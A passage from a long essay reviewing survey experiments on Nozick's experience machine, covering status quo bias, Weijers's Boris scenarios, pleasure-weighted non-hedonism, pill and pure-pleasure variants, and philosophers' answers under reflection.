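The groups are so small that each student counts for about four percentage points. The true figure behind the 50% could plausibly be from 30% to 70%, and the difference between Monaco and the second neutral version is about two people.

Reversing the choice may also change how much people trust the machine. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases* paper describes a scenario in which you are at a conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are inside one. You take a blue pill and wake in a slightly duller reality, where nearly all your friends and family either don't exist or are in machines of their own. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realize he isn't the person you know as Dad. A red pill would take you back and erase the memory of your visit. Weijers found that far more people chose the machine in this scenario than in Nozick's.

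Weijers thinks status quo bias is the best explanation, but he adds that people are used to computers crashing, so an unfamiliar machine seems risky to them. A machine that has already run your whole life without a fault seems much safer. He counts this fear of malfunction as part of the bias, since Nozick's thought experiment rules malfunction out. The fear is still worth separating from attachment to the present life, because a person could get over a distrust of machines and remain deeply attached to their life.

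### A stranger named Boris

Telling people that they already live in the machine reverses the direction of any status quo bias without removing it. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Weijers tested a scenario in which neither life was meant to be the default. In 2012, he surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios.

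Of the 79 students who read Nozick's original offer, 66 (84%) refused it. In De Brigard's second neutral version, 59% stayed in the machine. If the same population had answered both versions, at least 43% would have chosen the status quo both times, because the two figures add up to 143%. This is only a rough indication, since the two versions were given to different students in different years and De Brigard hadn't tested Nozick's own version.

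The scenario designed to remove the bias is about a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has been switched back and forth between reality and an experience machine without noticing. He has spent half his life in each. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers told the students to assume that the machine always works, to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and to say what would be best for Boris himself. About 55% chose the machine, while 16% accepted Nozick's offer.

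Rowland reports that 82 students read about Boris, but Weijers's paper gives the number as 77. Weijers's number must be right, because 42 out of 77 is 54.5%, the percentage Rowland reports, and no whole number out of 82 gives that percentage. With 77 students, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 66%, so it would be rash to say that most people favor the machine.

The rise from Nozick's scenario to the Boris scenario is 38 points in the paper, or 40 in Weijers's later slides. Weijers used two intermediate scenarios to find out what caused it. One offered the machine to the reader in cleaner wording, and the other to a stranger with an ordinary past. The table shows the three steps. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change of scenario had no effect.

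| What changed | Rise in the 2018 slides | p-value in the slides | p-value in the 2014 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner wording, still choosing for yourself | 16 points | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Choosing for a stranger | 12 points | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| The stranger has already spent half his life in the machine | 12 points | 0.025 | 0.457 |

The last row matters most because that step is intended to neutralize the status quo. A rise of 12 points in groups of about eighty would give a p-value far below 0.457, so the rise in the 2012 survey must have been only a point or two. The slides' figure of 12 points does match a survey that Weijers ran in 2011, in which 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris who had already spent half his life in it, and 45 of 93 chose it for a Boris who hadn't. The wording of that survey was slightly different, since students read that people in the machine still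 made autonomous decisions, whereas in the later version those people only felt as if they did.

One survey found that Boris's history had a moderate effect, and the other found almost no effect. These results only weakly support the claim that status quo bias in the narrow sense accounts for most refusals. The other two steps have better evidence.

The cleaner wording probably helped because so many students had disputed the terms of Nozick's version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused his offer showed imaginative resistance, meaning they didn't accept what the thought experiment stipulates, such as that the machine works perfectly. Weijers attributed another 10% of refusals to overactive imagination, including those of students who found the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia calls this unfair, because the machine's artificiality is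 one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Weijers also grants that students may have made up their reasons after deciding.

Choices made for a stranger are harder to interpret. They don't involve the reader's own life, so the rise could well be due to reduced status quo bias after all. Alternatively, people may be choosing by a different standard rather than a less biased one, because they are more cautious about imposing their ideals on others. Someone who would go through a lot of unhappiness for the sake of the truth might hesitate to recommend it to Boris, about whom they know little except that he has been happier in the machine.

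### People or reality

In *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011), Basil Smith offered another explanation of De Brigard's results. Students who unplugged would have lost everyone they knew. Those who refused may simply have wanted to keep the people they loved, and had no special fondness for the way things were.

Smith ran his own survey, with participants from two countries and a range of backgrounds. In one version, people who returned to reality would have to start again, make new relationships and get used to a new place, and 71% of those who read it preferred the machine. Weijers thinks this figure is close enough to De Brigard's 59% to suggest that students are fairly representative, and attributes most of the difference to Smith's emphasis on starting again. In another version, everything and everyone would be recreated in reality, so nothing would seem to have changed. Weijers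 replies in his slides that this version has the freebie problem, because people give up nothing by choosing reality.

Smith also complained that De Brigard's groups were too small and that he said too little about his procedure. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have made status quo bias look larger than it was, but thinks some of it would remain.

A more radical objection is that nobody can learn much from such surveys. In *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, his reply to Weijers, Smith argues that the tests are "almost worthless" because students filling in a form don't have the emotions of someone who faces the choice. According to the encyclopedia, though, calm people probably judge better. Calm is an advantage if we want to know what people would endorse on reflection, but they may be calm because they haven't pictured what they would lose. Smith's objection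 doesn't much help Nozick's defenders, because it applies equally to the 84% who refused Nozick's offer.

Weijers tested the importance of relationships directly in his 2018 survey of Americans recruited online. In his scenario, it was 2062 and respondents had been offered a permanent place in a machine they had already tried. Life in it was far more enjoyable, without the usual problems of health or disability. Each machine served only one person, who would meet no real people there but experience "enhanced versions" of their favorite ones. Of 140 people, 42% thought accepting would be best for them.

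A second group read the same story, except that all their friends, family and dependents had already accepted places in machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. Of these 101 people, 68% thought it best to accept. The difference of 26 percentage points from the first group is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The first result alone is a problem for anyone who relies on near-unanimous refusal. Weijers calls that story "basically a clean version of Nozick's original", although it also offers freedom from illness, which Nozick didn't mention. He reads the second result as showing that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, since the share who would stay outside fell from 58% to 32%. That doesn't follow, because the share of people who would stay doesn't measure how much they value reality, and a small loss could change many minds if many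 people were close to undecided.

The loss of company may not be the only cause, either. If everyone you trust has gone into the machine, you have some reason to think it's a good place to go, and you no longer have anyone to feel guilty about leaving. Weijers told both groups to ignore the effects on other people, but participants may still have felt guilty.

Weijers also looked at which traits predicted acceptance. In the first group, people were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality, were more closed-minded, or had felt depressed during the past week. He warns that some of these results may be flukes, because he examined many traits and didn't correct for this. The depression result makes sense if people are weighing pleasure against other things, since depressed people have more to gain. In the second group, these traits no longer predicted the answers, but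 people with supportive relationships were *more* likely to accept. They may have missed their friends and wanted the simulated ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appeared in the first group, who hadn't lost their friends.

### Whether loyalty is a bias

Status quo bias is by definition a mistake, so loyalty to the people already in your life is an example of it only if that loyalty is mistaken. Bostrom and Ord discuss a much weaker attachment. Experimenters gave some students a decorated mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered them all the chance to trade. About 90% kept what they had. Since the gifts were assigned at random, we would expect around half the students to have received the one they liked less. Bostrom and Ord allow that keeping the gifts might not be irrational, because the students may have grown fond of them, and acting on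 fondness is not a mistake.

If that can be true of a mug after a few minutes, it is surely true of a thirty-year marriage. A person who had moved to another city in their twenties might have married someone else and been equally devoted. Few people would conclude from this that they should be willing to exchange their spouse for a slightly better one, because part of loving someone is not accepting a replacement, even one with the same qualities.

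In *Intuitive Biases*, Weijers took the opposite view, that it would be irrational to prefer your real family connections to simulated ones that felt the same or better, since inside the machine you wouldn't know the difference. But this follows only if nothing matters except how things feel, which is the claim the experience machine is supposed to test. When a reviewer suggested that people in the reversed case might have good reason to keep the relationships they know, Weijers agreed. He said this was good news for hedonists, because it would mean people can rationally prefer the life they experience to a real one. In the abstract of his 2018 talk, he presented Smith's view that keeping existing relationships might be "a prudentially rational decision" as a possibility to investigate.

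Whether loyalty helps the hedonist depends on whether people are choosing to enter the machine or to leave it. A person who refuses to enter out of loyalty is turning down copies of their friends who would be more enjoyable company. They care about their actual friends and not just the experience of being with them, but according to hedonism only the experience affects how well their own life goes. So if loyalty explains the refusals to enter, Nozick was wrong only about which part of reality matters most to people.

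A person who refuses to *leave* the machine is loyal to friends who never existed. This looks more like a bias, although that would be hard to say to someone who had just learned that their children were simulated. Full information might not end the attachment, but it would remove one reason to stay, because the person would know that nobody in the machine would miss them.

Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, imagines a case meant to separate the value of other people from the value of reality. Everyone else is gone, and you can either stay in your familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates your old relationships. Both lives would be equally pleasant. He hasn't surveyed anyone, but he expects readers to choose the simulation, and concludes that reality matters less than people do. Many readers probably would choose it, but choosing simulated company when no other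 company exists doesn't show that it is as good as real company. A widower may spend his evenings watching old home videos, but he would still give them all up for an hour with his wife.

### How far the surveys help hedonists

Weijers lists more than two dozen philosophers who wrote or implied that the experience machine decisively refutes hedonism or mental-state theories generally. The surveys seriously weaken that claim. Weijers and Nicholls conclude that the premise about what the vast majority of reasonable people prefer is false when the scenarios are free of confounding factors. At least some of the refusals seem to come from distrust of the machine or attachment to a familiar life.

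It would be a mistake to conclude that people without these biases are hedonists. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the list of influences and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. But real people control the other characters in Second Life, which makes it more like Nozick's shared tank than his solitary one. Weijers concludes more cautiously that his scenario about Boris gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

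The 55% who chose the machine for Boris may have thought that reality was good for him but that so much extra happiness was better, as Rowland argues, so they needn't have thought that only pleasure mattered. The other 45% are harder for a hedonist to explain, because attachment to the present life can't easily account for their answer. Boris was equally used to both lives, and the students had no stake in either.

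## What people choose when the offer itself is changed

Since Boris stood to gain so much happiness in the machine, the students' answers don't show how much they valued reality. To find out, researchers have changed what people would gain or lose by accepting.

### When the machine is no happier

Rowland rewrote the story of Boris so that the machine had no advantage. In this version, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and half in reality. He can't carry on as before, because he will die unless he chooses one of two new lives, and he knows that both would be equally long and equally happy.

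Rowland recruited 81 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and asked them what would be best for Boris himself. Of these, 73 (90%) chose reality, and given the sample size, the true figure is plausibly between 82% and 95%. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. In Weijers's survey, where the machine was far more enjoyable, only 45% chose reality for Boris. Rowland surveyed a different population and changed other parts of the wording, but the 45-point gap is probably mostly due to the absence of that extra pleasure.

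The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes, and considers this mistake serious enough to "severely undermine" the study. Rowland had already replied to a referee who raised the point. Only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. Rowland also argues that people who saw no difference should have ticked the two boxes about equally often. If so, the sample included at most about 16 indifferent people, because only eight people chose the machine.

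The weak point is the assumption that indifferent people would split evenly. A hedonist with the slightest doubt should take reality every time, since they lose nothing by it (the freebie objection). We therefore can't tell from the ticked boxes how many people were nearly convinced hedonists. The written explanations are better evidence, because someone who was only hedging would have little reason to write that reality matters in itself. A third box would have been an easy improvement, but the encyclopedia's verdict seems too harsh.

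Stevenson has a related complaint about De Brigard's and Weijers's surveys, which also allowed only two answers. People couldn't say they didn't know, that the choice was hard, or how sure they were. This matters most when the result is close. A split of 55% to 45% could mean that the students were firmly divided, or that nearly all of them had little preference either way.

### Valuing reality and trading it away

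Rowland thinks many people hold a view called pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. On this view, living in reality is good for us in itself, but pleasure is a greater good, so a very pleasant life in an experience machine can be better for us than a much less pleasant one outside. Rowland's example is a person who is alone, achieves nothing and is in constant torment, and whose only hope of escape is the machine. We can think this person should plug in and still think contact with reality is worth something.

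This view could produce very different answers. Suppose, for example, that someone scores the pleasure of a life from 0 to 10 and adds 4 points if the life is real.

| Case | Machine | Reality | Better life on this view | What people chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland's Boris, equally happy either way | 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 | Reality | 90% reality |
| Weijers's Boris, much happier in the machine | 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Machine | 55% machine |
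| De Brigard, with a prison outside | 7 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Machine | 87% machine |
| De Brigard, with wealth in Monaco outside | 7 | 8 + 4 = 12 | Reality | 50% reality |

People presumably differ in how much they value reality. In Weijers's case, the machine offers 5 more points of pleasure than reality, so anyone who values reality at less than 5 points should choose the machine, and anyone who values it at more should refuse. An even split would mean that about half the students valued reality at less than 5 points and about half at more.

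The exception is the Monaco case, where this view can't explain why half the students stayed in the machine. With these numbers, attachment to their existing life would have to be worth more than 5 points to them.

Rowland also argues that De Brigard's results support pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, because far more students preferred the machine to prison than to Monaco. But a hedonist would expect that too, since the difference shows only that people care about how pleasant their lives are. Better evidence that they also care about reality comes from Rowland's own survey and from the 45% who chose reality for Weijers's Boris even though he would be much less happy there.

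A survey could test the view more directly by starting with Rowland's equal lives and making the machine a little more pleasant each time. If people were hedonists, all but a few who were hedging should switch as soon as the machine offered noticeably more pleasure. If Rowland is right, people should switch at different points, each when the extra pleasure outweighs the value they place on reality.

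Pleasure-weighted non-hedonism makes it harder to predict what people would endorse on reflection. If values add up as they do in the table, and there is no limit to how pleasant a life can be, then enough pleasure will outweigh any fixed value for reality. An ideal advisor who still cared about reality after learning everything relevant could therefore recommend a sufficiently blissful machine. For reflection to lead people to reject wireheading, it would have to do more than preserve their other values. People would also have to give those values enough weight, or hold that no amount of pleasure makes up for losing them entirely. Rowland's survey doesn't show whether people accept such a rule, because Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality.

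### A pill instead of a tank

In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested offers that were less artificial and less disruptive than being connected to a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of people accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, while 53% accepted an experience pill.

A majority took the artificial pleasure, as hedonists would hope, but the encyclopedia points out that the pill doesn't change how people perceive the world. It likens the pill to amphetamines or cocaine rather than LSD. Someone who takes the pill can still go to work, meet real friends and notice that it is raining, but their feelings may no longer fit what is happening to them. If their brother died, they would know it and still feel wonderful. The encyclopedia therefore describes the choice as one between pleasure and "affective appropriateness", or having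 feelings that suit the situation, and argues that we shouldn't compare the pill with the machine.

The comparison still seems worth making, because it is awkward for hedonists. More people accepted the pill than the machine. If both give equal pleasure, a hedonist has no reason to prefer the pill, while someone who cares about reality does. But 47% refused the pill even though it didn't take them away from the real world. Perhaps they objected to feeling happy at a funeral or worried about addiction, which is a reasonable concern with most drugs this pleasurable.

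Hindriks and Douven changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the whole 24-point rise to contact with reality. Swallowing a pill is also more familiar and less alarming than having electrodes attached to your brain. To separate these influences, a survey could offer a pill that causes a lifelong realistic dream, and a headset that lifts your mood but leaves your perception alone. If people refused the pill and accepted the headset, their main concern would be contact with reality rather than how the pleasure is delivered.

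Hindriks and Douven also offered a pill that improves overall functioning. Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine hardly apply to it, since someone who functions better can do more in the real world. People who accept this pill needn't be hedonists, so it is mainly useful for checking how many people simply object to pills.

Like wireheading, and unlike Nozick's machine, the experience pill produces pleasure directly, without simulating a life. It also leaves the rest of the person's life in place. Many people who dislike the idea of wireheading may be picturing someone who has stopped doing anything else, like Olds's rats at the pedal. Pearce hopes for blissful minds that go on thinking and exploring, which is closer to the pill that 53% of people accepted.

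### Bliss with no simulated life

Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that Nozick's machine and its later variants offer too much to test hedonism. They provide a "rich experiential life of manifold opportunities", possibly including the chance to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. A majority could therefore accept one of these machines without being hedonists.

The wording of the surveys supports this. In Weijers's story about Boris, the machine offers a "rollercoaster ride of remarkable experiences", in which people still feel that they are striving for their goals and sometimes grieving. Including grief makes the offer sound like a full life rather than just pleasure, which might well attract someone who thinks that pleasure is only one good among many.

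Inglis's alternative, the Universal Pure Pleasure Machine, maximizes pleasure for everyone in the world and offers nothing else, so it is much closer to wireheading than Nozick's tank is. Inglis reports that people widely rejected it, and concludes that Nozick was right to assume that most people are not satisfied with hedonism.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped Weijers's surveys had revealed many hedonists. If people cared only about pleasure, removing the simulated life should make no difference to them as long as the bliss was at least as great.

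Some of the rejection may not survive reflection, though. People who imagine this future may picture rows of motionless bodies with vacant smiles, and be disgusted. A hedonist can reply that the bliss would look this way only from outside, and that nobody would be outside to see it. The disgust might lessen if the future were described only as its inhabitants would feel it, although an experience with no content except pleasure is hard to describe.

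People probably also refuse because they expect endless bliss to become tedious, since every pleasure we know fades or becomes tedious. But the thought experiment stipulates bliss, which rules out boredom, so someone who refuses for this reason has not accepted the stipulation. Bramble's view of repeated pleasures, however, lets a hedonist reject Inglis's machine without imagining any boredom.

Some people may also doubt that they would still exist. Inglis's subtitle asks whether the machine would be suicide or nirvana, and philosophers have raised the same worry about Nozick's tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Christopher Belshaw that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust as a novelist would find this strange, so the machine would have to change their mind drastically to make them believe it. The encyclopedia replies that the thought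 experiment implies that you survive the change. That reply is fair for a simulated life, in which you could keep your character and most of your memories, but less convincing for pure bliss, which may leave no room for either. People who refuse bliss because they think they would not survive to enjoy it may have no objection to pleasure itself.

Asking about everyone at once also changes the question. People may judge a world by more than the pleasure in it, as with Ross's two universes, regardless of what they think is good for each person. They may also be unwilling to impose on everyone else something they would accept for themselves. And if universal bliss turned out to be a mistake, nobody would be left to notice and correct it, so caution alone might make people refuse.

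The universal offer is a cleaner test in another respect, because nobody has to stay outside to help other people. Still, Inglis's result is better evidence about hedonic maximization of the world than about hedonism about well-being. We could learn more by offering pure bliss to one willing stranger and Nozick's richer machine to everyone. If people refused only the first offer, they would be objecting to losing everything except pleasure, and if they refused only the second, to imposing the machine on the world. Most people would probably refuse pure bliss even for Boris, but the size of that majority is hard to guess.

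### Real notes and fake ones

These surveys ask people about devices that don't exist. The economists Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte designed an experiment with real goods, described in their registered plan, *Red or Blue Pill?* (2023). Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose, but this doesn't work for facts a person will never learn, because someone who chooses between the real thing and a perfect fake will know which one they got. Arrieta and Bolte avoided this problem by having participants choose for another participant, called Alex.

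Alex will receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Al Roth, with either handwritten notes from the authors to him or fake notes that nobody can tell from the originals. He will also receive some money. Participants know that Alex prefers the originals, and they answer twelve questions about whether he should get the originals or the fakes, usually with extra money on one side. The most that comes with the fakes is $50. Participants answer once for a case in which Alex will learn which notes he has, and once for a case in which he won't. Alex doesn't expect the money, which makes it harder for him to work out from the amount which books he got, according to *Gonzalo Arrieta defends his dissertation* (2024), a blog post that quotes the paper on this experiment.

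Suppose a participant gives Alex the original notes when the alternative is the fakes and $5, but chooses the fakes when they come with $7. This participant thinks the originals are worth between $5 and $7 to Alex. If the participant still values them at that amount when Alex will never know whether his notes are fake, the participant is treating Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs. A participant who thinks only beliefs matter should choose the fakes in that case for even one extra dollar. Someone whose valuation falls to $2 thinks that Alex's beliefs and having the originals both matter.

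Arrieta and Bolte planned to recruit 1,500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, which gives Arrieta's full surname as Arrieta Zefferino, reports that 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22% as depending only on beliefs, and 29% as depending on both. So about 71% seem to have thought that Alex was better off with the original notes even if he never found out.

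This experiment avoids many of the problems with the experience machine. Nobody has to imagine an unfamiliar technology, give up their current life or leave their family. Hedging can explain only small sacrifices. A participant who was 95% sure that only beliefs matter, but thought that the original notes would be worth $20 to Alex if that were wrong, should give up no more than $1 of his money.

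Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Forecasting experimental participants' value for satisfying preferences when beliefs are fixed*, call the experiment incentivized, meaning that choices have real payoffs. But the participants were giving up Alex's money, and people may be more high-minded with money that isn't their own. Some may have respected his wishes without thinking this would benefit him, and others may have disliked helping to deceive him.

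The result also supports desire-based theories at least as well as it supports Nozick, since Alex wants the original notes. To test Nozick's claim that reality matters whether or not we desire it, researchers would have to ask participants to choose for an Alex who didn't care whether the notes were real.

The stakes are also much lower than in the other surveys. Someone can think a real note is worth a few dollars more than a fake and still think a lifetime of bliss is worth more than reality. Pleasure-weighted non-hedonism would lead us to expect this combination. The registered plan also included a yes-or-no question about entering Nozick's machine, so that Arrieta and Bolte could check whether the people who valued the real notes were the same people who refused the machine.

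### Comparing the surveys

Smith complained that De Brigard and Weijers had surveyed only students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these studies were meant to check what philosophers had assumed about people's intuitions, not to find out what the whole world thinks. This defends the studies well, but it doesn't help answer Yudkowsky's question of what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, because students and American internet users may be a poor guide to that. The encyclopedia also suggests that most people might stop preferring reality as virtual reality becomes more familiar. If so, even a representative survey would have to be repeated.

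The surveys' wording varies so much that small differences in their results mean little. The percentages in the table are the shares of respondents who chose the machine or the pill, except in the last row.

| What the researchers varied | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | Weijers, 2012 survey | 16% of 79 |
| A short version of Nozick's offer | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
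| A more enjoyable life with no illness or disability | Weijers, 2018 survey | 42% of 140 |
| The same, after friends and family have entered their own machines | Weijers, 2018 survey | 68% of 101 |
| Already in the machine, with a prison outside | De Brigard | 87% of 24 |
| Already in the machine, with wealth in Monaco outside | De Brigard | 50% of 24 |
| Already in the machine, with a very different life outside | De Brigard | 59% |
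| Already in the machine, with new relationships to build outside | Smith | 71% |
| A stranger with an ordinary past | Weijers, 2011 survey | 48% of 93 |
| A stranger who has spent half his life in the machine | Weijers, 2011 survey | 60% of 124 |
| The same, with slightly different wording | Weijers, 2012 survey | 55% of 77 |
| The same, but equally happy in reality | Rowland | 10% of 81 |
| A pill that gives pleasure and leaves perception alone | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
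| Pure pleasure for everyone, with no simulated life | Inglis | Widespread rejection |
| Real or fake notes for someone who will never know | Arrieta Zefferino | 22% treated only beliefs as relevant to welfare |

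## Do people who reflect more answer differently?

Most people in these surveys had probably thought about the machine for only a few minutes. We can't survey an ideal advisor with full information and unlimited time, but we can compare people who have reflected more with those who have reflected less. Professional philosophers are the obvious group to start with.

### How philosophers answer

In 2020, PhilPapers, a website that indexes philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers. Its question about the machine was "would you enter?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 who answered said no, 13% said yes, and 10% gave some other answer. Among those who said yes or no, about 15% would enter, close to the 16% of Weijers's first-year students who accepted Nozick's original offer.

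If years of philosophical thinking pushed people strongly toward hedonism, we would expect a bigger difference. But the comparison is rough, because the survey left readers to fill in the details of the machine, as Bourget and Chalmers explain in *Editors' thoughts*. They add that perhaps they should have asked whether it is *rational* to enter. A philosopher who wouldn't enter may still think the machine would be best for them.

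The survey also asked about well-being. Of the 967 people who answered, 53% favored an objective list theory, on which things like knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Another 19% favored desire satisfaction, and 13% favored "hedonism/experientialism". We can't tell from the totals whether this 13% are the same people as the 13% who would enter the machine, because a hedonistic utilitarian may refuse and a desire theorist may accept. To find out, we would need to match each philosopher's answers to the two questions.

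Even a clear link between being a philosopher and refusing wouldn't show that reflection caused the refusal, because people who care unusually strongly about the truth may be more likely to become philosophers. When PhilPapers asked about the most important aim of philosophy, 56% chose understanding, 42% chose truth or knowledge, and only 13% chose happiness (people could choose more than one). Study and selection are also hard to separate in the philosophy of religion. Among specialists in that field who gave a definite answer in the same survey, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have persuaded some of them, but many presumably chose the subject because they already believed.

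When asked whether they would choose immortality, 45% of philosophers said yes and 41% said no, so they don't refuse every strange offer. This is only weak evidence against status quo bias, since someone immortal could keep the life they already have.

### The expertise defense

Some philosophers think we should trust philosophers' judgments about thought experiments more than those of untrained people, just as we trust a doctor's reading of an X-ray. This is called the expertise defense. If it is right, the surveys of students matter much less than philosophers' judgments.

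*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2019) tested this by giving philosophers and laypeople several versions of the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both groups answered inconsistently, the philosophers only slightly less so. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople showed imaginative failures, meaning that they rejected part of the thought experiment or added something to it. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," and another wrote that their girlfriend would be sad, although Nozick's conditions rule out such reasons.

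The consistency result is the less important one, because someone who says no to every version without thinking is consistent. It may also be reasonable to refuse the machine yourself while advising a stranger to enter, as it was for Boris, even though this is one of the inconsistencies that prompted Löhr's study.

The imaginative failures are more damaging, because an expert should at least be good at answering the question asked. Löhr accepts that the method is somewhat crude, since a short explanation makes it hard to tell whether someone has imagined a case properly. The philosopher with a husband and son may have understood the instructions but been unable to follow them. The encyclopedia compares this to telling jurors to suspend their moral judgment of a violent crime, which doesn't guarantee that they will.

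Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of how much these failures matter. Out of every 100 philosophers in the PhilPapers survey, about 77 refuse and 13 accept. If we discard 46% of the refusals, about 42 remain, which is about three times the number of acceptances. If everyone whose refusal we discarded would accept after imagining the case properly, acceptances would rise to about 49, slightly more than the remaining refusals. The true result is probably between these two, because a person who gives a bad reason for refusing may also have a good one.

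The encyclopedia concludes that anyone who wants to revive the expertise defense has the burden of proof. Its reasons are Löhr's results and the principle that, in a democratic culture, the burden should always fall on a group that claims privileged status. The second reason seems weak, since people can be equal as citizens without being equally good at judging arguments. Löhr's results are a better reason, but they only show that philosophers are not much better than other people at sticking to the thought experiment. Philosophers could still be better at judging what is good for people, though it is hard to see how anyone could test that without already knowing what is good for people.

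The evidence about students is weaker still. Weijers found no statistically significant difference between his philosophy and marketing students on any scenario. The lowest two-tailed p-value was 0.229, for Nozick's original offer, and the direction of the difference varied between scenarios. But all of these students were in their first year, so the philosophy students had little training. The groups were also small. If the 79 students who read Nozick's offer were split about equally between the two subjects, even a difference of three acceptances in one group and ten in the other would not have reached the usual 5% threshold.

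### When a theory overrules a first impulse

Philosophers also have theories, which may affect their answers more than any skill does. Nozick warned about this when he addressed readers who at first want to refuse the experience machine and accept it only after applying a theory.

Sometimes it is right to overrule a first impulse. A stick half under water looks bent, but we rightly conclude that it is straight because we have separate evidence about how water bends light. Similarly, someone might accept hedonism because of an argument that has nothing to do with the machine, such as Bramble's argument that nothing can benefit the dead. If the argument is good, they may be right to ignore their reluctance to plug in. But they can't then use their "yes" as further evidence for hedonism, because they based it on hedonism. If they have no separate argument and just find it obvious that only experience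 matters, their reluctance is a reason to question whether it is obvious.

Nozick's warning is therefore about what a "yes" can prove. It doesn't show that "yes" is wrong, or that the person has stopped reflecting. A "yes" supports hedonism only if a different reaction to the machine could have counted against it, so a reflective hedonist should be able to say what reaction would make them doubt the theory.

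The same problem arises for people who say no. The encyclopedia calls it the "textbook consensus". Undergraduate textbooks have long presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism, so a philosopher who feels tempted may remember the lesson and refuse. Nozick asked only those who would plug in to check their first impulse, but asking everyone would be fairer. If many philosophers learned their answer from the same few books, the roughly 1,260 refusals in the PhilPapers survey represent far fewer independent judgments.

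Philosophers refuse the machine at almost the same rate as first-year students, which counts against this explanation. If textbooks had turned many philosophers against the machine, they should refuse it much more often than the students do. But philosophers' own thinking may push them toward "yes" and roughly cancel out the textbooks' influence.

We can't tell from one answer per person whether reflection changed anyone's mind. *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* points out that reflection may either reinforce an initial impulse or revise it. A philosopher's refusal could be a first reaction that they never questioned, or one that they still hold after twenty years of criticism, and a survey would record both the same way.

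### Making people think for longer

A more direct approach is to make some people think harder and see whether their answers change. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) did this in *On Second Thought*, using five experiments with more than 1,800 people recruited online. They were testing the claim that survey answers are snap judgments, and that careful reflection would bring ordinary people's views closer to those of philosophers.

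They tried to encourage reflection in four ways. Some participants had to wait 40 or 60 seconds before answering, about twice as long as it took to read the longer cases at leisure. Others expected double pay for the "right" answer, knew that they would have to explain their reasoning in detail, or first solved a math puzzle meant to put them in an analytic frame of mind. A control group simply answered the question.

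In one of the cases, Wanda reads the correct time from a station clock that stopped days ago, and participants had to say whether she knows what time it is. Most philosophers say that she doesn't, while laypeople are divided. The other cases were about whether a hesitant student knows or believes a date she gets right in an exam, whether a film executive knew that a policy would make the studio's films better or worse, and whom a person's name refers to when someone else did the thing he is famous for. None of the cases involved the experience machine.

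Encouraging reflection made almost no difference. Of 18 comparisons with the control groups, Kneer and colleagues count two in which it had some influence, both in a repeat of the clock experiment. In both, people moved further away from the philosophers' answer, but only the effect of double pay was statistically significant when compared directly with the control group (p = 0.004, versus 0.15 for giving reasons). Overall, answers also differed little between people who took longer of their own accord and those who were quick, and between people who said they enjoyed analytic thinking and those who preferred to trust their feelings. The experiments could have missed small effects, but probably not medium ones.

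This is good evidence that an extra minute of attention doesn't change how people apply words like "know", but much weaker evidence about wireheading, which is a question about what to want. Kneer and colleagues cite research in which encouraging deliberation did change people's choices and moral judgments. In a 2012 study by David Rand and others, for example, people who had to wait before deciding how much to contribute to a group contributed less. If that finding holds, thinking for longer can affect what people choose, though it isn't obvious that contributing less is wiser.

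The experiments also tested only what Kneer and colleagues call "thin" reflection, which means paying attention and making an effort. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen has a thicker kind in mind, in which a researcher discusses the case with each person, varies the examples and draws out what their answer implies. Kneer and colleagues object that the thicker the reflection philosophers demand of survey participants, the less likely philosophers' own judgments are to result from it. This is a fair reply to philosophers defending their own intuitions, but it doesn't apply to idealized reflection, which isn't meant to describe what anyone actually does. An ideal advisor would have new facts, new arguments and perhaps new experiences, while participants in these experiments got only more time and a reason to concentrate.

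*Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect* (2026) later went further with cases like the film executive's. People are readier to say that someone knew about a side effect when it was harmful than when it was helpful. Three experiments were designed to reduce errors by presenting the harmful and helpful versions together, giving participants a test of reflective thinking, and explaining the effect to them. The paper disputes the view that the pattern is just a mistake. Researchers could similarly explain status quo bias to people who have refused Nozick's machine and then ask them again.

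### What a better test would involve

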